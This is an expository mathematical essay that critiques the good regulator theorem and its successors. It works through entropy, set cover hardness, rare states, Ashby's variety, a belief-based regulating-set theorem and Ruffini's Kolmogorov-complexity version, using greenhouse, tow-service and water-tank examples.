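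A good code has short words for common towns. As Grünwald and Dawid (2004) recall in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, the average length is smallest when q equals the actual outcome distribution, and the smallest average is the entropy. Adding up the cars by road instead of by town gives

H(Z) = min over q of Σ p(s) log₂(1/q(z(s))),

where z(s) is the outcome that the regulator's map produces in state s. Finding the best regulator then means choosing the map and the code together.

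One map sends s1 and s2 to a and s3 to b. Before the bypass, its best code uses 0.32 bits for a and 2.32 bits for b, for an average of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. Written this way, entropy resembles an average-case criterion, in which each state's loss is weighted by its probability.

The losses are unusual, however, because they depend on the whole distribution. After the bypass, the same map sends half the cars to each town, and the best code uses one bit for either town. The loss for towing a car from s3 to b has fallen from 2.32 bits to 1, and the loss for towing one from s1 to a has risen from 0.32 bits to 1, though the cars end up where they did before. An ordinary loss doesn't depend on frequency in this way. For example, a room that is two degrees too warm has a squared error of four, however often that happens.

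Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, considers what happens when the code is fixed in advance. Minimising the average code length is then the same as maximising expected utility, with log₂ q(z) as the utility of outcome z. With finitely many outcomes, one can also go the other way and turn any utility function into a code, by making q(z) proportional to 2 raised to the power of the utility. For a fixed q, the average length is

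Σ p(z) log₂(1/q(z)) = H(Z) + D(p‖q),

where D, the relative entropy, is never negative and measures how far the actual outcome distribution is from q. The fixed code acts as a goal, because it makes some outcomes better than others. When the code adjusts to whatever the regulator does, D is zero and the goal disappears.

A fixed code also removes the dependence of the best map on p(S). Suppose the office always uses one bit for a and two bits each for b and c. A service that sees which road a car is on should choose the reachable town with the shorter codeword, so cars from s1 and s2 should go to a both before and after the bypass. The frequencies change the average codeword length but not the best choice on any road. So averaging alone doesn't explain why the best action in s2 changes when the code isn't fixed. It changes because the code adjusts to the outcomes, giving a town that receives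 many cars a short codeword, which is a reason to send it more.

### Minimum-entropy set cover

When two towns are in reach of each road, three roads allow eight maps, few enough to check them all. Each added road doubles the number, so twenty roads allow more than a million. Computer scientists have shown that finding the best map can be very hard in general.

Halperin and Karp introduced the problem in a different context in *The minimum-entropy set cover problem* (2005). Given a set of elements and some subsets of it, which may overlap, the task is to assign each element to one subset that contains it, so that the shares of elements assigned to the subsets have the lowest possible entropy.

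When all states are equally likely, the regulation problem has this form. The elements are the states, and the subset for each outcome z contains the states in which some action leads to z. Assigning a state to a subset means choosing its outcome, and p(z) is the share of states assigned to z's subset. Any collection of elements and subsets can also be turned into a regulation problem. The elements become the states, each action corresponds to a subset, and ψ gives that subset's outcome if the subset contains the current state and some fixed reachable outcome if it doesn't.

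To handle unequal frequencies before the bypass, one can replace the three roads by ten equally busy ones, with five between a and b, three between a and c, and two between b and c. The service could then assign the five a–b roads to different towns, but this would be equivalent to randomising on s1, which never lowers entropy. The best map therefore stays the same.

Halperin and Karp's motivation came from genetics. A haplotype can be simplified to a string of zeros and ones, and an observation may leave some positions unknown, so the reading 0?1 fits both 001 and 011. Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret (2010), in *Minimum Entropy Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, explain why it makes sense to minimise entropy here. The most likely assignment maximises the product, over all observations, of the frequencies of the assigned haplotypes. These frequencies are unknown, and when one estimates them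 from the assignment itself, maximising the product amounts to minimising entropy.

In this application, it makes sense that the answer for one reading depends on the others, because a haplotype that explains many other readings is probably common. Conant and Ashby give no comparable reason for a regulator. A tow truck driver doesn't have to infer where a car belongs, and the number of breakdowns elsewhere isn't evidence about this car.

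Halperin and Karp proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for a very large class of problems, many of which have no known fast method. They also studied a greedy method, which finds the outcome within reach of the most unassigned states, assigns those states to it, and repeats. For the breakdown service before the bypass, the greedy method starts with a, which is within reach of 80% of the cars, and finds an optimal map.

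The greedy method can also miss the lowest entropy. Suppose four equally busy roads join five towns in a row. Each of the three inner towns lies on two roads, so the method may start with the middle one. The two remaining roads share no town, so they need one each, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. Using the second and fourth towns gives 1 bit. This is the smallest case with a gap in a family that Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret (2008) construct in *Minimum Entropy Orientations*. As the cases grow, the gap approaches log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits.

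It never exceeds that figure. Halperin and Karp showed that the greedy method is always within a constant of the optimum. *Improved approximation algorithms for low-density instances of the Minimum Entropy Set Cover* (Bonchiş and Istrate, 2012) gives this constant as three bits. Cardinal and colleagues reduced it to log₂ e, and their survey includes a short proof that one can restate in terms of code lengths.

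If there are n equally likely states and an optimal map sends a group of k of them to one outcome, each state in the group has a codeword of log₂(n/k) bits. The greedy method may split the group, but it always takes the largest set available. While j of the group's states remain unassigned, it could assign all j at once, so the set it takes has at least j states. Its codewords for the group are therefore at most log₂(n/k), log₂(n/(k − 1)) and so on up to log₂ n bits long. Together they exceed the optimal total by at most k log₂ k − log₂ k!, which is less than k log₂ e because k! is greater than (k/e)^k. The average excess is thus below log₂ e bits per state in every group, and so below it overall.

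Cardinal and colleagues also proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed improvement on log₂ e. Halperin and Karp, however, report a polynomial-time method that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum. The two results are compatible because a small percentage of a large entropy can still be many bits.

Better guarantees exist when each state can reach only a few outcomes. If every state can reach exactly two, as in the breakdown service, each state is an edge joining two outcomes in a graph, and the regulator points each edge towards one of its ends. Cardinal and colleagues showed that finding the exact optimum remains NP-hard even for graphs that can be drawn without crossings. But pointing each edge towards the end that lies on more edges comes within one bit of the optimum. Before the bypass, 80% of the cars can reach a, 70% can reach b and 50% can reach c, so this rule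 sends s1 and s2 to a and s3 to b, which is optimal. Bonchiş and Istrate give a method whose guarantee improves on the greedy one whenever the average number of outcomes a state can reach is below e (about 2.72).

The entropy criterion causes the difficulty. With a fixed loss for each outcome, a regulator that sees the state can pick the best reachable outcome for each state separately, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of state–action pairs. Krishna and colleagues find a similar contrast when decisions extend over time. Standard problems with fixed rewards and discounting, in which later rewards count for less, can be solved in polynomial time. But when the quantity to minimise at each step is the entropy of the distribution over states, it is NP-hard even to get within some fixed number of bits of the optimum for a single player whose moves have fully predictable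 effects.

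## States that never occur or almost never occur

Suppose the greenhouse could also face a fourth kind of weather, a gale. In a gale, heating makes the air hot, idling keeps it warm, and venting lets the wind in under the roof and wrecks the greenhouse. The other three kinds of weather work as before, so in every state some action produces warm air. But the greenhouse stands in a sheltered valley where gales never happen, and p(S) gives them probability zero.

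A controller that heats in frost and vents on mild and sunny days keeps the air warm every day, so H(Z) is zero. Its response to a gale doesn't affect H(Z), because gales have probability zero. Each of the greenhouse's two earlier optimal maps can therefore be combined with any of three responses to a gale, giving six optimal maps. Only two of the six would keep the air warm in a gale, and another two would wreck the greenhouse.

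### The lemma at probability zero

In their lemma, Conant and Ashby claim that for every state s in S, the set of outcomes ψ(r, s) with joint probability p(r, s) above zero "has only one element". If s has probability zero, every joint probability p(r, s) is zero, so the set is empty and the lemma as written is false.

They then restate the lemma in words, but this version fails for a different reason. It concerns the actions that have positive probability given the state, and a regulator can have such actions even for a state that never occurs. Suppose gales never occur, and a controller would respond to one by tossing a coin to choose between idling and venting. The controller has two possible outcomes in that state, warm air and a wreck, but it can still be optimal because the coin toss never happens. The proof can't exclude this controller because it works by shifting probability from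 one outcome to another, and a gale has none to shift.

The theorem's last step, which keeps only one action in each state, still works. In a gale it removes the coin toss without changing H(Z), so there is still a map from all of S to R. However, Conant and Ashby let the choice of action be arbitrary. That is harmless in states that occur, but in a gale the action kept may be venting.

The theorem holds only for states with a probability above zero, which form the distribution's support. In each of these states, an optimal regulator produces a single outcome, and a simplest optimal regulator also takes a single action. In any other state, the simplicity condition can limit the regulator to a single action but can't determine which one.

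In modern notation, the lemma is H(Z|S) = 0, which means that someone who knows the state has no uncertainty about the outcome. The restriction to states with positive probability is built into this notation, because the standard definition of conditional entropy, given in *Envelopes of upper bounds for nonbinary constant-weight and constant-composition codes* (Akhiiarov, Boyvalenkov and colleagues, 2026), averages only over conditions with positive probability. A gale has probability zero, so the conditional probability of an outcome given a gale would be zero divided by zero, and the average leaves it out. The coin-tossing controller therefore satisfies H(Z|S) = 0, although its response to a gale is random.

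Harwood's proof in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also holds when an input never occurs, but the paper's summary of the result does not. Harwood compares the overall outcome distributions that two possible actions for an input would produce. If the input never occurs, these distributions are identical, and any mixture of the two actions gives the same entropy. Harwood concludes that the two actions must lead to the same outcomes given that input, but this is true only if the input occurs.

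Probabilities of exactly zero can arise in practice. Conant and Ashby define p(S) by the relative frequencies of the states, so anyone who estimates these by counting will give a frequency of zero to any state missing from the record. If each day has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a gale, independently of other days, a ten-year record has a 69% chance of containing none.

They remark that h will change along with p(S), but that doesn't prepare the controller for the first gale either. As long as p(S) gives gales zero probability, every response to them is equally optimal, so the controller meets the first gale with whichever response it happens to have.

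### The cost of an error in a rare state

If gales have a small probability ε, and the other probabilities are scaled down to make room, an outcome entropy of zero requires warm air in gales too, so an optimal controller has to idle in them. This holds for any positive ε, even one in a trillion.

Exact optimality thus changes abruptly at zero, but the cost of an error does not. If a controller sends gales to one wrong outcome and otherwise keeps the air warm, H(Z) rises from zero to

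h₂(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)).

| Probability of a gale, ε | Cost of one wrong outcome, h₂(ε) | Cost divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 8.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0114 bits | 11.4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000021 bits | 21.4 |

The plain error rate, which is the share of days with a wrong outcome, is a useful comparison. It is the average of the 0–1 loss, one of the goals that *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) discusses. This loss is 1 for each error and 0 for each success, so every error counts equally, however rare it is. Rare errors add more entropy per unit of probability, as the last column of the table shows, but the increase is only logarithmic, so entropy gives rare states little protection. Between the first row and the last, gales become 10,000 times rarer, and the total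 entropy from mishandling them falls by a factor of about 3,800.

The formula also gives the amount of error a regulator can make while staying close to the minimum entropy. If the minimum is zero, a regulator within 0.01 bits of it may send states with a total probability of about 0.086% to one wrong outcome. Within 0.1 bits, the total rises to about 1.3%. Only the combined probability of these states matters, so a controller might mishandle a thousand kinds of rare weather and still be within 0.01 bits of the minimum.

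### Several wrong outcomes

For a given total error probability ε, errors add the least entropy when they all lead to the same wrong outcome, because merging outcomes never raises entropy. Errors spread evenly over k wrong outcomes add h₂(ε) + ε log₂ k bits. When ε is one in a thousand, that is 0.0114 bits for one wrong outcome and 0.0180 bits for a hundred. The largest error probability that adds no more than 0.01 bits falls from 0.086% with one wrong outcome to about 0.053% with a hundred.

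A similar formula applies when the lowest possible entropy is above zero. Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, presents a known bound on how far the entropies of two distributions can differ. Suppose one takes an optimal regulator and changes what it does only in states with a total probability of ε. At most ε of the outcome probability can move. If there are M possible outcomes and ε is small, the bound implies that H(Z) rises by at most

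h₂(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1).

The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain one can be about a quantity after making a guess that is rarely wrong. Sason also gives a case that reaches the bound exactly. One distribution assigns probability 1 to a single outcome, and the other divides the probability it doesn't assign to that outcome equally among the rest.

The increase in entropy can be much smaller when the outcomes are already spread out. Suppose the breakdown service also covers a farm track between a and b, where one breakdown in a thousand happens. Before the bypass, one of the best maps sends about 80% of the other cars to a and 20% to b. Cars from the track should go to a, but sending them to b raises the entropy by only about 0.002 bits, because many cars already go there. The general upper bound on the increase for three towns is 0.0124 bits.

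The entropy added by these errors is guaranteed to vanish as ε approaches zero only if the number of possible outcomes is finite. Sason notes that entropy need not be continuous when there are infinitely many. Wentworth likewise remarks, under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, that the proofs there assume finitely many values. The exception matters little in practice, because errors on one day in a thousand would have to be spread evenly over about 2⁹⁸⁹ different outcomes to add a whole bit.

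### What a nearly optimal regulator can leave out

An exactly optimal regulator on the turning dial needs a different turn for each starting position, even if some are very rare, as long as none has a probability of zero. A nearly optimal regulator can ignore some positions completely.

Suppose the pointer starts at 0 in 90% of cases, at 1 in 9%, at 2 in 0.9% and at 3 in 0.1%. The next table compares four regulators meant to bring it to 0. Each makes the correct turn from some positions and no turn from the others.

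| Starts handled correctly | Error rate | H(Z) | Information about S in the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.521 bits |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.509 bits |
| 0 and 1 | 1% | 0.085 bits | 0.436 bits |
| 0 only | 10% | 0.521 bits | 0 bits |

The third regulator is within 0.1 bits of the minimum, but it treats positions 2 and 3 as if the pointer were already at 0. If its map is a model of the dial, the model omits half the positions. The loss is small because the pointer rarely starts at positions 2 and 3, so they contribute only 0.071 of the 0.521 bits of entropy in S.

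Work on data compression explains why the rare states are the ones to drop. In *Variable-length compression allowing errors*, Kostina, Polyanskiy and Verdú (2014) study how short a code can be on average if it may be wrong with probability ε. They prove that the best code keeps the most likely messages, gives shorter codewords to the likelier ones, and encodes the rest as the empty string. If dropping whole messages can't use up the error allowance exactly, the code may have to randomise, but for at most one message.

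Kostina and colleagues also study the least information about the source that any method needs at a given error rate, which they call Erokhin's function. It applies to the dial because choosing a turn amounts to guessing the starting position. At an error rate of 1%, the function is 0.426 bits, slightly less than the third regulator's 0.436. Reaching it requires random choices, so a regulator that uses the least information for a given error rate need not be a map. The function falls to zero once the allowed error rate reaches the combined probability of all states except the most likely one. On this dial that happens at 10%, where a regulator that never moves the pointer stays within the allowed error rate.

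For a system with only two states, the tutorial *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) gives the information needed as h₂(p) − h₂(D), where p is the probability of the rarer state and D is the allowed error rate. Suppose a controller has to distinguish gales from all other weather, and gales occur on 1% of days. It needs 0.081 bits a day to be right every time, or 0.035 bits if it may be wrong on 0.5% of days. If it may be wrong on 1% of days, it needs none, because it can act as though gales didn't exist.

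For a regulator with limited memory, it often makes sense to represent common states in more detail than rare ones, since that detail improves more of its outcomes. But this makes good performance weaker evidence of a complete map, and real regulators are unlikely to be exactly optimal. Later theorems about agents support similarly weak inferences about transitions that rarely happen and distinctions that tasks rarely test.

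### Harmless and disastrous errors

As the comparison of two heating systems showed, H(Z) doesn't reflect how bad an error is. When the controller otherwise keeps the air warm and gales come once in a thousand days, making the air hot in a gale raises H(Z) by 0.0114 bits, and so does wrecking the greenhouse. One wrong outcome can raise H(Z) more than another only if it is less common on other days, as in the farm track example, and an outcome's rarity is a poor indicator of how much harm it does.

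The plain error rate has the same fault, but it is easy to repair by weighting the failures. A designer can give a wreck a loss of a million and a hot day a loss of 1, so that a wreck once in a million days adds as much to the average loss as a hot day every day. The entropy formula has no term for such weights. A designer using entropy would have to change the definition of the outcome, as Wentworth does with coin flips, or change the probabilities of the states. A criterion that counted every state equally would not need the weights, because one failure in a gale would be enough to fail the controller.

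### Giving every state a positive probability

A defender of the theorem can reply that the gap for states with zero probability is easy to close. Hardly anything that could happen has a probability of exactly zero, so one can give every state some positive probability, however small. The support then includes every state and the theorem applies to all of them, so an exactly optimal greenhouse controller would have to idle in gales.

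This reply works for the exact theorem. It does little for nearly optimal regulators, because mishandling an added state with a probability of one in a million raises the entropy by only about 0.00002 bits if there is one wrong outcome. Nobody could detect a difference that small by watching the greenhouse. An observer would have to watch for about three million days, or more than 8,000 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one gale.

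The designer could instead assign gales a much higher probability than their real one. At 10%, a wrong outcome in gales would raise the entropy by 0.469 bits, which is hard to overlook. Statisticians do something similar to prove limits on worst-case performance. As Scarlett and Cevher explain, they choose a set of cases that are hard to tell apart and average over them, since the worst case is at least as bad as the average. Exaggerating the probability does no harm in the greenhouse, because the maps that keep the air warm in all four kinds of weather are optimal under any distribution.

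However, p(S) would no longer give the relative frequencies of the states, which Conant and Ashby require it to do. In other problems, the exaggeration also makes regulation worse by their own measure. Before the bypass, 20% of the breakdown service's cars come from s3, its quietest road. Suppose the service counts them as 40% to avoid neglecting them, and scales down the other two roads to 37.5% and 22.5%. By these figures, s3 and s1 are the busiest roads, so the best maps send the cars from both to b. Under the real frequencies, these maps have an outcome entropy of 0.881 bits, compared with the 0.722 bits the service could have had.

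## Regulation judged without a probability distribution

Fourteen years before the good regulator theorem, Ashby measured regulation without using probabilities. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) defines the variety of a set as the number of distinct elements in it, or the base-2 logarithm of that number. A list of twelve letters that contains only a, b and c has a variety of three, or 1.58 bits, however often each letter appears. Variety also depends on the observer, because someone who can't tell warm air from hot will count fewer outcomes.

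Suppose a greenhouse controller keeps the air warm in all weather except a gale, when the air becomes hot. If gales never occur, the outcomes have a variety of zero bits. If gales occur at all, the variety is one bit, whether they come every week or once in a million days. The entropy of the outcomes, by contrast, would be almost zero if gales came once in a million days.

Only the first error of each kind adds to the variety. Once hot air is among the outcomes, the controller can overheat the greenhouse on every sunny day as well, and the variety stays at one bit. Like entropy, variety also doesn't depend on which outcomes are good, so a greenhouse that is always wrecked gets the best possible score, zero.

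Judging the breakdown service by variety removes the dependence on traffic. No town lies on all three roads, so at least two towns must receive cars. Six of the eight maps use exactly two towns, so each of the six has a variety of one bit both before and after the bypass. The service never has a reason to change its map, but it has no reason to prefer the map that sends 80% of the cars to one town over the map that splits them evenly.

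### The law of requisite variety

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. An opponent picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the outcome. The game is too easy if one column gives the same outcome in many rows, so Ashby considers tables in which no column repeats an outcome. The turning dial gives such a table, with starting positions as rows and turns as columns, because the same turn takes different starting positions to different end positions.

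If the table has c columns, any one outcome can appear in at most c rows, once in each column. To cover r rows, the regulator needs at least r/c different outcomes. In logarithms,

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(actions).

This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby also put as "variety can destroy variety". If the regulator of the turning dial can turn the pointer by only 0 or 1 steps, the four starts have a variety of two bits and the two actions have one, so at least one bit must remain in the outcomes. The regulator can reach this limit by bringing starts 0 and 1 to position 1, and starts 2 and 3 to position 3.

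Under the law, a starting state that occurs once a century counts as much as one that occurs daily. The law concerns only how many actions the regulator has, not whether it uses the right ones. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, describe it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a system to cope with its environment. One of Ashby's exercises concerns an insect whose optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying twenty bits a second. The insect faces ten dangers, each of which may be present or absent in a given second, so ten bits a second would be enough to report them all. The nerve can carry 2,000, but this capacity does not ensure that the insect responds correctly, since an insect with the same nerve could always fly towards the danger.

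Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam add that a system's complexity depends on the level of detail at which one describes it. Their version of the law requires the system to have enough complexity at every level.

Ashby also covers tables in which an outcome can repeat within a column, which reduces the variety the regulator needs. If an outcome can appear up to k times, the lower bound falls by log₂ k. Pressing the reset dial's button gives the same outcome from all four starting positions, so the bound falls by two bits and no longer requires the regulator to vary its actions.

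### Why the 1970 lemma needs entropy

The 1956 book also has an entropy version of the law, which in the notation of the 1970 theorem is

H(Z) ≥ H(S) + H(R|S) − H(R).

The term H(R|S) measures how random the regulator's action is once the state is known. Ashby points out that, as far as this term goes, the bound is lowest when R is a determinate function of the disturbance. This resembles the determinism that Conant and Ashby later proved, although it concerns a lower bound on entropy, not the entropy itself. In the version that counts outcomes, Ashby assumes determinism rather than deriving it, since the rules of the game require the regulator to specify "one and only one move" for each row.

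Without that rule, an optimal regulator can produce different outcomes in the same state. Suppose the breakdown service sends cars from s2 to town a and cars from s3 to town b, and tosses a coin to choose between the two towns for each car from s1. Only a and b receive cars, so the variety is one bit, the lowest possible. The 1970 lemma, that each state leads to a single outcome, is false for this regulator. The service would not be optimal under the entropy criterion, because before the bypass its outcomes have an entropy of 0.993 bits, and it could achieve 0.722 bits.

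The lemma also fails when success means keeping the outcome within a set of good outcomes, which is the definition Conant and Ashby started with. In another exercise from Ashby's book, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy whoever comes by pouring gin for Mrs B and sherry for either man, without knowing how likely each guest is to come. If the cellar also contained brandy, he could toss a coin to choose between gin and brandy for Mrs B, and the randomly chosen drink would always be acceptable.

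The lemma's proof fails at the same step in both cases. Conant and Ashby move a little probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one, which lowers entropy. This shift doesn't change variety unless an outcome disappears, and it doesn't change the goal-set criterion if both outcomes are good. The lemma holds only in special cases, such as when the regulator can hold the outcome constant or when only one good outcome is reachable from each state.

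The last step of the 1970 proof still works under both measures. Keeping only one of the regulator's actions in each state can't add a new outcome or turn a good one into a bad one, so if any regulator is optimal, some map from states to actions is optimal too. The lemma also showed why every optimal regulator must be close to a map, but that doesn't follow under these measures. A designer may prefer a map because it is simple, but a regulator can succeed without being one.

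Using probabilities does not by itself restore the lemma. Under average squared error, a room one degree too warm is as bad as one that is one degree too cold, so a regulator can randomise between the two without increasing the error. Randomising does increase entropy, because entropy is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different outcome distributions always has more entropy than the average of their entropies. This is why the regulator in the 1970 theorem must be deterministic.

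### A good regulator theorem for every good regulator

Virgo and colleagues return to the goal-set idea and obtain a theorem about models without using probabilities. Their regulator is an agent with internal states, coupled to an environment that changes over time. At each step the agent takes an action that depends on its internal state, the environment responds and sends back a sensor value, and the agent updates its state. If x is the agent's state and y the environment's, one step is

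(y′, o) = e(y, a(x)) and x′ = u(x, o),

where a(x) is the action, o is the sensor value, and e and u are fixed functions. Nothing in the system is random.

One example is a water tank with a pump, where the water level can be 0 (dry), 1, 2, 3 or 4 (overflowing). While the pump is off, water flows in and the level rises by one each hour until it reaches 4. While the pump is on, the level falls by one each hour until it reaches 0. A float then reads "low" at levels 0 and 1, "middle" at level 2, and "high" at levels 3 and 4. The controller turns the pump on after a high reading, turns it off after a low one, and otherwise leaves it alone. Its internal state is whether the pump is on or off.

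The good set, G, contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. Here these are the six combinations in which the level is 1, 2 or 3. A system in G may not stay there. If the pump is off at level 3, the tank overflows an hour later, and if it is on at level 1, the tank runs dry. The other four combinations form a loop.

| Pump | Level | Next level | Reading | Pump afterwards |
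|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | 1 | 2 | middle | off |
| off | 2 | 3 | high | on |
| on | 3 | 2 | middle | on |
| on | 2 | 1 | low | off |

These four combinations form a regulating set, which Virgo and colleagues define as a nonempty subset of the good set where a system that is in it at one step is still in it at the next. A system that starts in a regulating set therefore never leaves the good set. An agent counts as a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

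The model is built from the regulating set, V. For each agent state x, let B(x) be the set of environment states y for which the pair (x, y) is in V. Virgo and colleagues interpret B(x) as the agent's belief, when it is in state x, that the environment's state is in this set. In the tank, B(off) contains levels 1 and 2, and B(on) contains levels 2 and 3. These beliefs separate possible environment states from impossible ones without assigning probabilities.

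To count as beliefs, the sets have to change sensibly as evidence comes in. Suppose a person knows only that the level is in B(x), what the pump is doing, how the tank works and what the float now reads. B(x′) must include every new level that is possible given this information. For example, if the pump is off and the level is 1 or 2, it will rise to 2 or 3. A high reading leaves only level 3, the controller switches the pump on, and B(on) includes level 3. A middle reading leaves only level 2, and the pump stays off. B(off) includes level 2 but also level 1, which the person could have ruled out. The definition allows this because an agent may forget information it doesn't need.

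The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator, with good set G and regulating set V, if and only if B meets three conditions: the beliefs update consistently, at least one agent state has a non-empty set of beliefs, and the beliefs in every agent state imply that the goal is met. The proof matches these to the three conditions on V.

1. V is closed over time if, whenever y is in B(x), the next environment state y′ is in B(x′). Sorting these cases by sensor value gives exactly the rule for consistent updating.
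2. V contains some pair (x, y) if and only if some B(x) is not empty.
3. V lies within G if and only if, for every x, all the environment states in B(x) are good ones when paired with x.

Virgo and colleagues describe the beliefs and goals as the regulating set and the good set "in disguise", and call the proof rather straightforward. The algebra only renames the theorem's assumptions, but the renaming shows that an observer can always describe successful regulation as belief updating. The theorem applies even to needlessly complicated regulators, and the agent doesn't have to see the environment's full state. It covers only deterministic systems. Virgo and colleagues expect it to extend easily to environments with several possible next states and no probabilities, but say that the extension to random environments is not obvious.

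Unusually, the theorem also allows the model to be of an environment the agent doesn't inhabit. If the agent would succeed in some other environment, an observer can also interpret it as having a model of that one. A device that would work in a thousand different tanks has a thousand possible models, and its behaviour doesn't single out one of them.

### The doorstop's beliefs

The doorstop's belief never changes, because it has only one internal state and B assigns the whole regulating set to that state. The state carries no information about the environment or the regulating set, however complicated they are.

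Suppose the tank had an overflow hole instead of a pump, and the hole kept the water from rising above level 3. If the water started at level 1, 2 or 3, it would stay within the good levels. The hole's belief is always that the level is 1, 2 or 3, whereas the pump controller's beliefs change as it switches on and off. Both meet the definition of a good regulator, and the theorem applies equally to both.

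### What happens outside the regulating set

Within the regulating set, a rare event counts as much as a common one. Because the system is deterministic, a storm that comes once in 10,000 days must result from something in the environment's state, such as a slow clock. A regulating set that contains any day from this cycle must also contain the storm, and the agent has to get through it, because failing on that one day would take the system out of the good set.

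The theorem requires nothing outside the regulating set. A good regulator needs only one starting point from which it succeeds forever, and it may fail from all the others. A system can have several regulating sets, so the observer has some freedom to choose among them. The largest gives the broadest guarantee, but even it may leave out most of the states in which a designer would want the agent to work.

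The same limit applies to sensor values that the agent's beliefs rule out. According to B(on), the level is 2 or 3 while the pump is on, so the next reading should be middle or low. If the float reads high, no level is consistent with both the beliefs and the reading, so the set of possible new levels is empty. Any new beliefs include the empty set, so the consistency rule is satisfied whatever the controller does next.

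Suppose someone rewires the controller so that a high reading while the pump is on turns the pump off. Its beliefs stay the same, and so does its behaviour in the regulating set. But if the tank starts at level 4 with the pump on, the original controller lowers the level to 3, keeps pumping and enters the regulating set. The rewired one lowers the level to 3, switches the pump off, lets the tank overflow, switches the pump on again and repeats this forever. By the theorem's standard, the two are equally good regulators with the same model.

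The 1970 theorem's requirements don't apply to states with zero probability, while the worst-case theorem's don't apply to states the system never reaches from the regulating set. A worst-case theorem therefore covers rare states much better than the entropy criterion does, but its domain is also limited, and someone has to decide whether that domain is large enough.

### Judging a regulator by one record

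Ruffini removes the distribution over states in another way, by judging the regulator on one actual sequence of outputs, z. The measure of success is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, K(z), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints z. A thousand-day record in which the greenhouse is warm every day has a very short program, while a record with no pattern needs a program about as long as the record itself.

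The world, W, and the regulator, R, are both deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. One run, with the regulator on, gives the output z_on. Another, in which the regulator sends only zeros, gives z_off. The regulator is good if it makes the output simpler, so that the gap

Δ = K(z_off) − K(z_on)

is above zero.

This measure needs no p(S), but it gives rare errors about as little weight as entropy does. If the greenhouse is hot on one day in a thousand, the program also has to specify the date, which takes about 10 bits. The entropy is 0.0114 bits a day, or 11.4 bits over the thousand days. Ruffini notes that for long records from a source with stable statistics, the complexity per symbol converges to the source's entropy rate. So even when a regulator is judged without a probability distribution, a disaster that happens once barely worsens its score.

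The two measures differ when the outcomes follow a pattern. If the breakdown service's cars go alternately to a and b, the outcome entropy is one bit per car, but a short program can print the whole record. Like entropy, Kolmogorov complexity does not measure whether outcomes are good, and a greenhouse wrecked on the first day produces a very simple record.

### Information shared by the regulator and the world

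For Ruffini, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes the world's program shorter to describe. The number of bits saved is the mutual algorithmic information,

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

where K(W, R) is the length of the shortest description of both programs together. The regulator need not contain a working copy of the world for M to be positive.

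The main theorem gives an upper limit on how probable any particular pair of world and regulator is, given the output:

P(W, R | z_on) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where C is a constant. The derivation starts by giving each program of length ℓ a prior probability of 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves it. Once the output is known, the probability of a pair that would produce it is about 2^(K(z_on) − K(W, R)). The world's program plus a fixed amount of code is enough to print z_off, so K(W) can't be much smaller than K(z_off). Substituting this limit and the definition of M into the exponent gives M(W:R) − Δ − K(R), apart from a constant. Ruffini then drops K(R), which can only make the limit looser.

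The conclusion drawn from this, that a large gap makes a small M exponentially unlikely, is correct for a single pair with a small M. But M can never exceed K(R) by more than a constant, because a regulator can't share more information than it contains. With K(R) left in the exponent, the limit is therefore about 2^(−Δ) for every pair, even those that share a great deal. Sharing raises a pair's probability only relative to other pairs whose separate programs have the same lengths.

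The larger difficulty is that many individually improbable pairs can have a high combined probability. For example, suppose a machine displays a hidden, patternless string of n bits unless a button is held down, when it displays n zeros instead. The regulator is a brick resting on the button. The display is very simple with the brick in place and takes about n bits to describe without it, so Δ is close to n. But the brick itself takes only a few bits to describe, so it can share only a few bits of information with the machine.

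Each such machine has a probability of roughly 2^(−n) given the display of zeros, as the theorem allows. But there are about 2^n of them, one for each hidden string, so their combined probability does not shrink as n grows. A large gap is therefore compatible with a regulator that contains almost no information about its world, and Ruffini's stated result that M is very likely to be close to Δ does not follow from the theorem.

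Ruffini acknowledges that one run can't prove that the regulator has a model, and gives examples in which the output is simple although M is close to zero. Ruffini gives these examples as the reason for moving to probabilities. But the version published in 2026 makes a stronger claim in its discussion, that a regulator with a nontrivial gap "must carry algorithmic information about the world". *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) also takes the theorem to show that a regulator shares information with its world, and bases a general account of agents on that claim.

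### The probability in the prior

Ruffini calls the results "distribution-free", and they require no distribution over states, outputs or disturbances. But the theorem does use a distribution over programs, a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length. This prior makes some explanations of the output more probable than others, and the left-hand side of the theorem would be undefined without it.

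Unlike p(S), the program prior does not have to be estimated from past weather, and changing the programming language alters the results only by a constant factor. But that factor can matter for short records, and Ruffini does not give C a value. The prior also gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, regardless of how often those worlds occur. A controller built for a particular greenhouse has to regulate that greenhouse even if the shortest description of it is long.

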